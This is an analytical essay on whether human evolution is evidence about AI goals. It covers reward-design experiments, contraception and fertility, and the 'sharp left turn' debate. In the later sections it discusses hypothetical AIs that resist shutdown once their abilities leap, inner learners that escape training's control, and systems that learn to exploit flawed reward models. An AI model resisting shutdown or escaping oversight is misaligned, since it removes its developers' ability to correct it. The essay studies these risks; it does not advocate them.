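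An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn the value of water indirectly. It must happen to drink, cross the grid and eat before thirst returns, and then repeat the trip until its estimates of future reward connect the drink with the meal. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately. The table also gives a fed agent more reward if it is thirsty. This probably means very little, because fed states are so rare that Singh and colleagues left them out of their analysis, but someone who read only the table could easily mistake it for a liking for thirst.

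The second experiment produced something like play. The grid contained two boxes, and any food inside escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised hungry agents less when a box was half-open, so they practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat. When food arrived, they started eating at once, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes to get food.

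### A short-sighted forager

A simpler case shows how a proxy can help and when it stops helping. Suppose an animal can spend a day either eating berries, which adds 1 unit of fitness, or digging up a tuber, which adds nothing that day but 5 units when the animal eats it the next day. The animal can learn how rewarding each action is on the day it acts, but it can't connect digging with the next day's meal.

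If a creature's reward equals its fitness, it learns that eating berries gives a reward of 1 and digging gives 0, so it eats berries every day. Now suppose it also inherits a liking for digging.

| Reward for a day's digging | What the animal does | Fitness over 100 days | Fitness if there are no tubers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal to fitness) | Eats berries | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Digs and eats tubers on alternate days | 250 | 0 |
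| 6 | Digs every day | 0 | 0 |

Any digging reward between 1 and 5 works. Below 1, the animal prefers berries, and above 5, it digs another hole instead of eating the tuber it has found. The thirst penalty had a narrow useful range for a similar reason. An animal that could plan two days ahead wouldn't need the proxy, because it could compare 5 units from a tuber with 2 from berries.

The same reasoning applies to Singh and colleagues' agents. Their learning method eventually finds the best behaviour for any reward, so with unlimited time the agents would have little need for a thirst penalty. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, explicitly treats reward design as a way to compensate for an agent's limited computation.

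In these experiments, agents rewarded for drinking or opening boxes in themselves did much better than agents rewarded directly for fitness. So selection hasn't necessarily failed when an animal's drives aim at something other than genetic fitness. People's indifference to how common their genes are is weak evidence that selection did a poor job, although contraception shows that people can satisfy the drives it produced without reproducing.

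The last column of the forager's table shows the disadvantage of a liking for digging, which works very well where there are tubers but is fatal where there are none. The animal rewarded for fitness itself does equally well in both places. Singh and colleagues changed the positions of food and water, but water always made eating possible, so they never tested their best reward in a world without that connection.

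In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), simulated creatures' reward functions kept changing as they learned, without intervention from the researchers. The population abandoned a harmful behaviour that its rewards had originally encouraged, and learned to respond appropriately to new objects. If an animal's drives are fixed at birth, a drive that encourages harmful behaviour cannot be corrected in this way during the animal's lifetime.

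### What the small worlds leave out

Singh and colleagues tested every reward on their list rather than simulating evolution, so their results show which reward was best but not whether natural selection would find it. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* partly addresses this question by reporting an evolutionary search that found rewards that helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did. But searching for a few numbers or a short formula is much easier than evolving a nervous system that can detect hunger, danger or a suitable mate.

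The agents were also too simple to acquire goals of their own. Each kept a table of the future reward it expected from every action in every situation, and usually chose the action with the highest value. The table could contain errors, but the agent had no separate representation of what it was trying to achieve. The experiments therefore show why a good reward might differ from fitness, but leave open whether a more capable learner would pursue its reward or something else that had been correlated with it.

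These creatures also couldn't find out what had shaped them. The forager can't discover that digging is only useful because of tubers, and no simulated agent could work out that its designers were counting meals. People and language models can learn what shaped them, and to study that difference, researchers would need creatures that can represent both their reward and the fitness it stands in for, in a world where the two start to conflict.

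## Whether humans kept the goals that hunter-gatherers were selected for

Unlike the simulated creatures, people found out what had shaped their drives. Biologists have had a mathematical theory of inclusive genetic fitness since the 1960s, yet hardly anyone who understands it has made genetic fitness an aim in life. Writers on AI risk have built an argument on this fact:

1. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness in the ancestors of modern humans.
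2. Humans do not pursue genetic fitness as such.
3. Therefore, training a system on an objective need not produce a system that pursues that objective.

The weak conclusion is that a mismatch can happen. The strong conclusion is that engineers should expect one and won't be able to predict what the system will want instead. The strong conclusion also requires that AI training resemble evolution in whatever caused the human mismatch, and that engineers fail to notice or repair the result. In much of the dispute, critics attack the strong conclusion while defenders argue for the weak one.

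Other species add little evidence beyond the human example. No animal pursues genetic fitness, but the millions of nonhuman species aren't independent examples, because they all lack that goal for the same reason, which is that their brains can't represent a gene. This also makes them poor evidence about a learner that can represent its training objective.

### From taste buds to superintelligence

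Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from a phrase by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their reasoning that natural selection can't tailor an individual organism's behaviour to a particular situation. If taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

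Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. The sensor makes people want more food like the last mouthful, and their brains work out how to get it. In the ancestral environment, this led to better-fed parents and more children. In a rich country, it can lead people to eat chocolate, become obese and find fewer partners, and evolution has had too little time to change the sensor. On his account, people inherited sensors and drives, not the goal of being a successful forager. Because nobody asks what would have helped their ancestors, and foragers had no chocolate, he finds it not quite right to say that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society.

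Hubinger and colleagues also point to humans' ability to plan. They note that plants only follow responses that evolution has already selected. Humans search for ways to get what they want, so they can do things that never occurred in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. When their aims differ from fitness, planning can lead them to act in ways far from what would maximize it. They suggest that deciding not to have children may be an example.

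Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the strong conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the fourth chapter, they imagine aliens who have studied human evolution. The aliens could work out that people crave sugar, fat and salt, but wouldn't foresee ice cream or sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response by the economist Robin Hanson, also lists contraception and the peacock's tail among the book's examples. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

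### Honey, fat and ice cream

The 2007 essay describes a scoop of ice cream as having more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Taken one ingredient at a time, that is wrong. These are approximate figures by weight:

| Food | Sugar (%) | Fat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honey | 80 | 0 |
| Bone marrow | 0 | 80 |
| Human milk | 7 | 4 |
| Vanilla ice cream | 21 | 11 |

Foragers work hard to get both sugar and fat. Honey supplies roughly 15% of the calories of the Hadza, who forage in northern Tanzania, and they rank it as their favourite food. People fall ill if they eat nothing but lean meat, so hunters prize fat animals and break bones for the marrow. Ice cream combines sugar and fat in an unusual way, but every forager had tasted a weaker version of the combination in breast milk. The bigger change is in supply, because a city dweller can get ice cream from a freezer,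 while a Hadza man has to climb a tree and face bees to get honey. People seem to have kept the forager's tastes, and can now satisfy them far beyond the point where doing so helps.

The book suggests that the aliens might have guessed bear fat with honey and salt flakes instead. *And it was surprisingly good* reports the results of a taste test by a blogger who bought a jar of bear fat in November 2025. Of the six tasters who filled in a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one rated them equal. Both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10. The tasters had volunteered, may have enjoyed the novelty, and were comparing the bear fat with their memory of ice cream.

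Yudkowsky replied that if the snack were so good, somebody would be selling it. Other commenters pointed out that people can't farm bears the way they farm cows. One added that the fat in cream is dispersed in water, so a bowl of cream is easier to digest than a bowl of tallow. Such reasons are easy to find afterwards, but to predict chocolate ice cream from human biology, the aliens would have needed to know about domestication, parasites, milk and the chemistry of other species.

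The aliens' task involves two predictions. Knowing the reward, they predicted fairly well which features of food people would like, but they could not predict which product people would make once they had cattle, freezers and supermarkets. The example is therefore better evidence that products are unpredictable than that motives are. That is limited comfort for a developer, who might know that an AI values satisfied users and still have no idea what it would build to get them.

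*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects to the sucralose example because evolution favoured reproduction, not calories. Sweetness used to indicate energy, and extra energy used to help people reproduce. Now, where food is plentiful, overeating harms health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories may improve people's reproductive fitness. The objection is fair, but people choose sucralose to stay slim or healthy, not to spread their genes, so any benefit to fitness is a coincidence. The example still supports premise 2, though it doesn't show an inherited drive leading to disaster.

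### How many children people raise

Contraception separates sex from pregnancy much as sucralose separates sweetness from energy. It reduces the number of surviving children by less than a comparison of birth rates with foragers suggests, because forager women who live through their childbearing years typically have five or six children, and a little over half of those children reach the age of 15.

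| | Births per woman | Children who grow up |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers in anthropologists' studies | 5 to 6 | about 3 |
| Foragers, average over the long run | unknown | about 2 |
| World today | 2.2 | about 2.1 |
| South Korea in 2024 | 0.75 | about 0.75 |

The second row follows from arithmetic. If women had always raised three children each to adulthood, each generation would have been 50% larger than the last, and a population of 1,000 would have passed ten million in 23 generations. Humans lived as foragers for far longer than that but still numbered fewer than ten million before farming, so famines, epidemics or violence must have cancelled the growth of the better periods. An average woman today therefore raises about as many children as an average forager did over the long run, though today's average is falling and women in most countries now have too few children to replace the population.

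The better evidence for premise 2 is that people have far fewer children than they could. A couple in a rich country could feed and raise ten children, but most choose to have one or two. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, the blogger TekhneMakre points out that men rarely want to donate sperm. A father of two who had 200 more children by donation would multiply his direct reproduction about a hundredfold, with very little effort. A few men do this, and some fertility doctors have committed crimes to do it, but almost everyone else passes up the chance.

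Kaj Sotala, a writer on psychology and AI, thinks contraception changed less than people suppose. Foragers sometimes kill or neglect newborns they can't support, so a child's survival has always depended on its parents wanting to keep it alive, as well as on their desire for sex. Family size has also long depended on circumstances. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful. Sotala cites a 2022 poll in which only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children.

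A commenter replied that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. Selection would have strongly favoured a woman who could prevent an unwanted pregnancy over one who had to go through with it. Both points can be right. People do have a direct desire for children, but in the ancestral environment the number of births didn't depend on that desire alone, because sex led to pregnancy and long breastfeeding spaced the births out. With contraception, the number of births depends more on how much people want children.

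Sotala answers that sperm banks did not exist in the ancestral environment, so evolution never selected for using them. This explains men's indifference to them very well, but it is also an instance of the weak conclusion, because a drive that served the objective in one setting failed to extend to a new and much better opportunity.

Soares makes the same point with thought experiments. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that would more reliably find safe places with plenty of food. Or suppose you could die now and be replaced by whatever arrangement of your atoms would best spread your genes. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept both offers. Most people would presumably refuse, and would still love their children if the children somehow swapped their genomes for silicon. Nobody has run these experiments, but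 the results are hard to doubt.

Soares also claims that the future would be bad if an AI valued goodness only as people value genetic fitness. He reasons that two sets of aims that agree under ordinary conditions tend to diverge when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme. Human birth rates can't establish this, because people have never pursued any of their aims with that kind of power.

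### Whether selection had a single target

Sotala's main objection is to premise 1. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and isn't what selection favours. In his example, a moth owner who likes pale moths lets more of them mate. The gene for paleness leaves 45 copies for every one in the parents, and the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. These two fitness figures measure how strongly the owner selected for paleness.

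Natural selection's criterion, unlike the owner's, keeps changing. When factory soot blackened English cities, birds found pale moths more easily and dark ones spread, until cleaner air reversed the change. In some bacteria, the favored strain changes in a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and an antidote kills its rivals. Once every survivor is immune, bacteria that stop making the toxin save energy, and later so do those that stop making the antidote. Then none are immune, and making the toxin is an advantage again.

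Sotala concludes that selection gave people many separate drives, including desires for sex, for their children's survival and for making art, and that people still act on them. The balance between these drives has always shifted with culture. Developers, unlike nature, can keep their training criterion fixed. He thinks the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that AI systems will keep the goals that training favours.

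His critics replied that the traits weren't arbitrary. Pale moths spread when paleness helped them survive and reproduce, and dark moths spread when darkness did, so a single criterion explains both changes. One commenter generalized the point by arguing that an animal that grows long fur in the cold and short fur in the warm has one conditional trait, which selection favours in every climate. On this view, fitness amounts to an enormous list of such conditions. Selection favours the whole list, but no animal carries it all out because a genome or brain that did so would be too complicated.

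This reply is convincing, and it undermines Sotala's hopeful conclusion about AI. If complexity was the obstacle, a steadier criterion would not have removed it. Selection and gradient descent both favour any goal that fits the cases so far, and which goal emerges depends partly on which is simplest. An AI trained on examples of human values could therefore learn a simpler goal that also fits those examples.

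The claim that people kept their drives holds up better, but the same drive can produce new behaviour. Another commenter distinguished drives that specify an action, such as breathing, from abstract ones such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death. For most of history, the abstract drives didn't lead anyone to eradicate a disease, because nobody knew how. Then people with the same drives eradicated smallpox through a worldwide campaign. Someone watching only behaviour might have thought a new goal had suddenly appeared.

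Sotala finds this example reassuring. He argues that human values can't have changed beyond recognition, because ancient people would have understood a story about heroes who destroyed a disease, just as modern readers understand the characters in Homer. He accepts that a drive may have quite different effects in a new setting, but denies that the human record gives reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable.

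However, he compares earlier people with later people. The equivalent question in AI is whether an earlier version of a model would recognise the aims of a later one. Engineers want to know whether the model's aims match the training objective, and the Homer example isn't evidence about that, because two generations can understand each other perfectly while neither cares about gene frequencies.

### Humans as an evolutionary success

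Cannell disagrees in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He accepts that individual people don't consciously maximise fitness, but thinks only the fitness they achieve matters. There are about 8.3 billion people and a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, our close relatives, so humans have done tens of thousands of times better by number of genome copies. If brains with their own goals usually ruined a species' fitness, he argues, archaeologists should have found the remains of other species that became intelligent and stopped reproducing, but they have found none.

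TekhneMakre objected that selection within a species favours relative frequency, not total numbers. A gene that gives its carriers an advantage over their neighbours can take over the population even if the species then dies out, much as aggression spread while average fitness fell. A gene that puts its carriers at a disadvantage will disappear, even if it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that genomes have evolved defences against genes that spread at the expense of the rest. TekhneMakre granted this, but thought that nearly all the selection that shaped human brains was within the species.

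They also disagreed about which period to judge by. TekhneMakre argued that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that it temporarily increased their numbers because power is useful for almost any goal. On this view, what people do once they no longer have to struggle to survive shows what they want. Cannell called this circular because it relies on a forecast that humans' success in multiplying will end. But people's present choices are also evidence, and people tend to have fewer children as their countries grow richer.

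Evolution could in principle correct the trend. Suppose 1% of people inherited a desire for large families that doubled their number of surviving children, and passed it on perfectly. By the one-gene formula, their descendants would make up half the population after about seven generations, or 175 years. Real desires are only partly heritable and culture can override them, so the change would take longer. Even 175 years, though quick for evolution, is long enough for people to completely change how they reproduce. Retraining an AI is much faster, but it too works only while the developers can still change the system.

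*The Evolution Argument Sucks* extends the defence of human success by arguing that selection favours inherited traits rather than DNA molecules, since an animal that packed extra copies of its genome into every cell would gain nothing. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, which is fairly close to wanting their traits to persist. The essay also suggests that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left people less time for the work that led to industry and today's population. Commenters doubted that anyone could test this. Even if it is true, it defends evolution's results without showing that fitness is a human goal.

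Near the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre stopped calling humans "misaligned with evolution", because evolution has no preferences about the future for humans to violate. The replacement term, "selection-misaligned", means that a process selects for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. The new term is clearly better because it keeps the weak conclusion without treating evolution as a designer.

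Cannell's argument matters more for what happens after a mismatch. He compares the whole AI industry with evolution, and the population of AIs with humanity. A population can do well by some measure even when most of its members aren't aiming for that, because their errors partly cancel. He concedes that this fails if a single AI suddenly takes control. By analogy, he gives only a 50% to 90% chance that the outcome for human genes would have been reasonably good if one medieval person had gained the power to remake the world.

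### Fresh learners in a new world

Pope is best known in this debate for denying that human evolution predicts sudden gains in AI capability, but he also has two objections about goals. The first is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could only adjust their reward system to suit things they did have concepts of. Pope says that expecting those adjustments to make people want fitness once they had learned the concept is like trying to land a plane at a particular airport by shaping its fuselage before take-off.

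A critic objected that ancestral people surely had related ideas, such as having many descendants or a powerful family. Pope replied that people do value these more than genetic fitness, as his account would predict. Kings have gone to great lengths to secure an heir, and billionaires leave fortunes to their grandchildren, but few have shown much interest in spreading their genes through sperm banks.

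People learned about genetic fitness only after selection had fixed their innate rewards, and nobody rewards them for pursuing it. Their indifference to fitness is therefore a poor test of what happens when a learner, such as a language model, has the concept of the objective early on and training rewards behaviour that matches it. But their indifference does show that a mind can understand the objective without adopting it.

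Pope's second objection is that people raised among foragers and people raised in modern cities are different learners, each of whom started with a new brain and learned from their own surroundings. The usual worry about AI concerns a single system that trains in one setting and then operates in another. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system tested in two settings, so in Pope's view the human example exaggerates how far an AI's behaviour will change after training.

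On this account, a child who eats ice cream learns to want more because innate circuits respond strongly to it. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this may be difficult, because developers often use a second neural network to supply the reward and don't know exactly what it will reward.

That admission weakens the objection more than he allows. The child's brain is new, but selection shaped its reward circuitry in an earlier environment, and that circuitry responded strongly to a food no ancestor had eaten. A learned reward model that gives a high score to an unfamiliar kind of bad answer has the same fault, and a system trained against it will learn to produce such answers. The comparison is a reason for developers to examine how their reward model scores unfamiliar cases, but it is no evidence that a finished system with fixed weights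 will develop new aims.

### Testing and repair

In his 2025 review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill emphasised that developers can do things evolution couldn't. They can observe an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour. They can also shape a mind in detail instead of choosing among random genomes, examine its internal workings to some extent, and train against a desire for power. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly notes that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, add clever test cases and make changes.

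Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had misread the role of the analogy. In Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution only to argue that the relation between training and preferences is complicated, even within a single training run. The rest of its argument depends on other premises, namely that some complications are hard to detect and fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built other AIs. MacAskill's list mostly concerns the whole process of developing an AI, in which people inspect a result and try again.

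Another participant objected that few readers would notice such a careful distinction in a popular book, and that an argument about a single run matters little unless it connects to how companies train. Still, Gillen's version is the better argument. It also limits what the hunter-gatherer story can show. The history of life provides an example of a complicated relation between selection and preferences. But nobody was trying to find or repair such complications, so it provides no evidence about how hard that is, and the strong conclusion has to rest on evidence from AI.

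A commenter on Gillen's reply observed that modern people gained far more options along with a new environment, including ways to satisfy a drive without its old consequences. An AI that went from answering questions to controlling laboratories and factories would undergo a similar change. Developers can't safely give it that power as a test, and it may detect a simulation. They can test smaller increases in freedom, but the hardest case would still come last.

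### Innate rewards and learned values

Pope and others prefer a narrower comparison like Byrnes's, between a person's innate rewards and the values the person learns from them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work endangers the world. They argue that selection works like an engineer who only adjusts the program that trains a network, so nobody should be surprised if the network has quirks that don't follow from the engineer's objective. They expect training the network directly to give more predictable results.

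Barnett and colleagues give the example of a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest. The child will very probably come to think so too, and they take this to show that "you do get what you train for". Societies do pass on rules of this kind, but twin studies generally find that growing up in the same home, which affects people's religious affiliation a good deal, has very little effect on their adult personality, such as how cautious, ambitious or kind they are.

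Learned values depend on the order of events as well as on which sensors fire. In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein reported that children who ate an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy tended to avoid it afterwards. It tasted as sweet as before, but their brains had associated it with nausea. An observer could have predicted this by knowing about the treatment, but not from the innate liking for sugar alone. This fits the view that researchers can predict goals better by looking at what a learner experienced than by naming a single objective.

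Adults can even act on their values when doing so conflicts with their innate rewards. People fast, take vows of celibacy and go on hunger strike. Many avoid heroin because they expect it to be extremely rewarding. These people have learned to care about health, God, justice or their families, and they use those values to decide which rewards to seek. So the narrower comparison suggests that a trained system will want a mixture of things that accompanied reward during training, some of which may later override the reward. It doesn't predict that the system will want its reward signal above everything else.

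That is less alarming for AI than the evolutionary story, but it is unclear how much less. Nobody can write down the brain's reward function, so researchers infer much of it from what people and animals turn out to want. They then use it to explain those same wants, which makes the link between rewards and wants look more predictable than anyone has shown it to be. To test that link properly, researchers would have to specify the rewards in advance, train many learners under them, and predict what the learners would prefer in new situations. Researchers routinely do this with neural networks, though it would be unethical with children.

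Selection tested innate rewards over an enormous number of lives and removed many that led to ruin, at least under ancestral conditions. The simulated agents showed that the best reward for a limited learner may not resemble fitness and can take a long search to find. Developers have had only a few years to search for rewards to train models with, although they can also show a model examples of the conduct they want, which a genome cannot provide for a child.

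## The rapid rise of human culture as a forecast for AI

People went from stone tools to spacecraft in a few tens of thousands of years, with much the same brains and innate drives throughout. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that AI systems will make a similar leap, which he calls a "sharp left turn". An AI's abilities would suddenly extend far beyond its training, until it mastered fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. At the same time, it would stop showing the good behaviour that its developers had trained into it.

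His precedent is human evolution. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because their general ability to reason also worked for rockets. Attachment to genetic fitness didn't carry over to new circumstances in the same way, as the use of contraception shows.

Soares thinks competence and goals behave differently because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, just as counting apples and counting sheep teach the same arithmetic. Varied training therefore pushes minds towards a shared set of skills. Nothing similar pushes them towards the goals their developers want, since those skills serve almost any goal, and most goals give a capable agent a reason to resist shutdown. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to accept shutdown and to answer moral questions correctly. After the AI's abilities leap, the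 training to accept shutdown no longer works, although its training against sloppy reasoning still does.

He adds that the leap need not involve an AI redesigning itself, because humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He also anticipates the reply that humans owe their power to inventing culture, which an AI that develops within our culture can't invent again, but he chooses not to argue the point.

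### What death used to erase

Pope's 2023 essay turns that reply into a mechanism, built on his point that death erases nearly everything an animal has learned. To estimate how much is lost, he conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2 \times 6.3\times10^{8}\ \text{s} \approx 1.26\times10^{9}\ \text{updates per generation}$$

If people pass on even one in 10,000 of their brain updates through culture, that is still about 100,000 updates for every round of selection. The figure is rough because it assumes that a brain update adds at least as much useful skill as a round of selection, and nobody has measured how much either adds.

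On this account, human brains became better learners gradually rather than suddenly, but the improvement mattered little while what each individual learned was lost at death. Culture then let people build on the enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation.

Pope argues that gradient descent has no such reserve, because each update builds on the last. Developers do train many new models from scratch, but he points out that each leading model uses far more computation than its predecessor. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only

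$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{1000}+\dots=\frac{1}{9}$$

of the newest model's computation, so recovering all of it would add just 11%. This part of the argument has weakened, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP and successive models may use similar amounts. Even so, recovering the work of ten equally large training runs would give a factor of ten, not 100,000.

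Researchers have also tried training with one learning process inside another. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner process as for the outer one. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

He concludes that a developer could reproduce the human leap, by the same mechanism, only by meeting three conditions:

- The developer deliberately creates an inner learner, comparable to the brain's learning process, whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
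- The inner learner gets billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process.
- The outer process never supervises or interrupts the inner learner.

Pope compares these choices to those of an imaginary car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Engineers elsewhere worry that their own cars will also explode once they become powerful enough. Then they discover that EVO-Inc. is run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. The engineers still have to prevent fuel fires, but EVO-Inc.'s crash records won't help them do that, and might even mislead them into putting armour between the driver and the wheels.

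### How much one explained case counts

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and drew several replies. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects that understanding the cause of a historical event doesn't make the event irrelevant. He argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady progress, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness all along, a sharp left turn in AI would surely have seemed less likely. So the actual history must make it seem at least somewhat more likely.

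Pope replied that the human leap is evidence for a general tendency towards leaps only if it would have been less likely without one. Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that such a tendency exists, and suppose the tendency would have made the human leap certain.

| Chance of the human leap without a general tendency | Confidence in the tendency after seeing the leap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
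| 50% | 46% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 100% | 30% |

Pope is in the last row, because he thinks the leap was inevitable once culture could accumulate and learning was no longer lost with each generation. He considers Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible. His method is right, and it makes the dispute about how well anyone understands what happened to early humans. Anyone less certain than Pope should still treat the human case as some evidence for a similar leap in AI, though perhaps not much.

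Mowshowitz also disputes the three conditions, arguing that an inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately, and that it would only need to be strong enough to escape the outer process's control, not billions of times stronger. Pope replied that he had listed what it would take to repeat the human mechanism, not every way an AI could go wrong. That is a fair answer, but it makes the list less reassuring, because failing to meet the conditions rules out only one route to a leap.

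Mowshowitz says of the parable that if EVO-Inc. had dominated the market and built the world's most functional cars, its landmines would be some evidence of whether companies avoid obvious dangers. Pope thinks this misses the point, because evolution isn't an organisation and doesn't make decisions like one. But the parable assumes that somebody has already found the landmines, and in the human case that is disputed.

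### Culture in other animals

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, and a co-author doubt that anyone has found the causes of human culture's rapid rise. They note that animals pass information to their offspring in many ways besides DNA, including chemical signals before birth, teaching and the dams that beavers leave behind. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. These make up about 10% of the neurons in some regions of a monkey's cortex, so they infer that monkeys had plenty of capacity for imitation. They ask why so much of the benefit of passing on what brains had learned remained unused if it was so valuable.

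A commenter replied that these channels are much weaker than speech. A beaver's dam changes the surroundings of the beaver's offspring, but they don't learn from it how to build a better one. Other animals may therefore pass on some of what they learn without accumulating improvements.

A simple model shows how much that difference could matter. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of useful knowledge and passes on a fraction $r$ of everything it knows. The total eventually settles at

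$$K=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

With $r$ at 50%, a species can accumulate at most two generations' worth of discoveries. The limit rises to ten generations' worth at 90% and a hundred at 99%, and there is no limit if nothing is lost. A species could therefore pass on knowledge imperfectly for millions of years, then gain a great deal from a modest improvement in retention. This partly rescues Pope's mechanism, although it doesn't explain what caused the improvement.

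Kulveit and the co-author suggest other possible causes of culture's rapid rise. Fire reduced the energy people spent on digestion, symbolic language let them compress and copy ideas reliably, and better coordination let groups specialise and trade. Culture may also have become a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread, varied and competed much faster than genes. The crucial event could even have been when people discovered a particular idea that their brains had long been able to transmit.

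Comparing modern people with chimpanzees can't easily show what caused the human leap, because thousands of generations of life with culture have reshaped human brains. Kulveit and the co-author compare this to studying chihuahuas to find out why wolves became dogs, when a chihuahua's harmlessness is a result of domestication rather than its cause. Their objection weakens Pope's confidence that nothing similar can happen in AI. It gives little support to Soares either, because nobody can say that AI developers are about to repeat the human leap if its cause is unknown.

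### A designer instead of natural selection

In January 2025, Byrnes reviewed the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and replaced the evolutionary story with an invented one. An intelligent designer, Ev, gives early humans their learning algorithm and innate drives, then leaves them to develop on their own. They invent science, technology and ways of satisfying their drives that Ev never planned for. Ev is like an engineer who writes a learning algorithm and a reward function, and Byrnes had compared evolution to such an engineer since 2021. The story doesn't depend on how much learning was lost at death, so Byrnes's concern would remain even if Pope is right about the human leap.

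That concern is about learning without a teacher. People generate new ideas, select those that make sense, and build on them. Mathematicians did this for thousands of years without anyone giving them the answers. Byrnes expects trouble if an AI can run the same cycle by itself, because it will reach situations and options that its developers never considered. If people remain part of the cycle and understand each advance, they have a chance to correct the AI's aims as its abilities grow. Although he ends up mostly pessimistic, Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that good conduct will carry over to new situations more readily than competence does. He traces much of the disagreement to how closely each side expects people to supervise AI.

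In one such cycle, a model produces many answers, trains on the ones that a checker rates highly, and repeats. This goes furthest in chess and formal proofs, where checking is reliable. Pope says in an exchange with Mowshowitz that in most other fields, the checker's ratings eventually stop tracking quality, and further training no longer helps. A company can't find out which of two military strategies or scientific theories is better as easily as it can check a proof.

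In early 2026, Byrnes told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that he still expected the decisive change to come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI. He said he thinks language models get most of their power from imitating people, and struggle more the further they get from anything people have written. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much they could do. Language models' mathematical results later that year count against his view of their limits, at least where a computer can check the answer.

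### Models that work on their successors

Pope allowed that AI could progress rapidly in two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out training data that gave them new abilities. Either would create a feedback loop across training runs. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to test along the way. Mowshowitz replied that both closely resemble culture, since people also work out how to teach each other and create teaching material.

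By 2026, AI had begun helping to develop better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it says of AI that fully designs its own successor, "We are not there yet". *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) describes an assessment in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Most of the staff involved in the assessment judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

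METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of twice the old rate. An eightfold increase in code has apparently produced a much smaller increase in progress, though the two comparisons cover different periods.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Outsiders can therefore judge the acceleration more easily than its cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. He says that, by naive extrapolation, AI that can improve itself without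 people is less than a year away.

A factor of 2 is far smaller than the 100,000 that Pope calculated for culture, so the evidence so far fits his expectation of a less abrupt rise. But a feedback loop could speed up progress even without wasted learning to recover. Seventeen successive doublings would multiply the rate of progress by more than 100,000. The supply of computers, experiments and reliable tests would limit these doublings.

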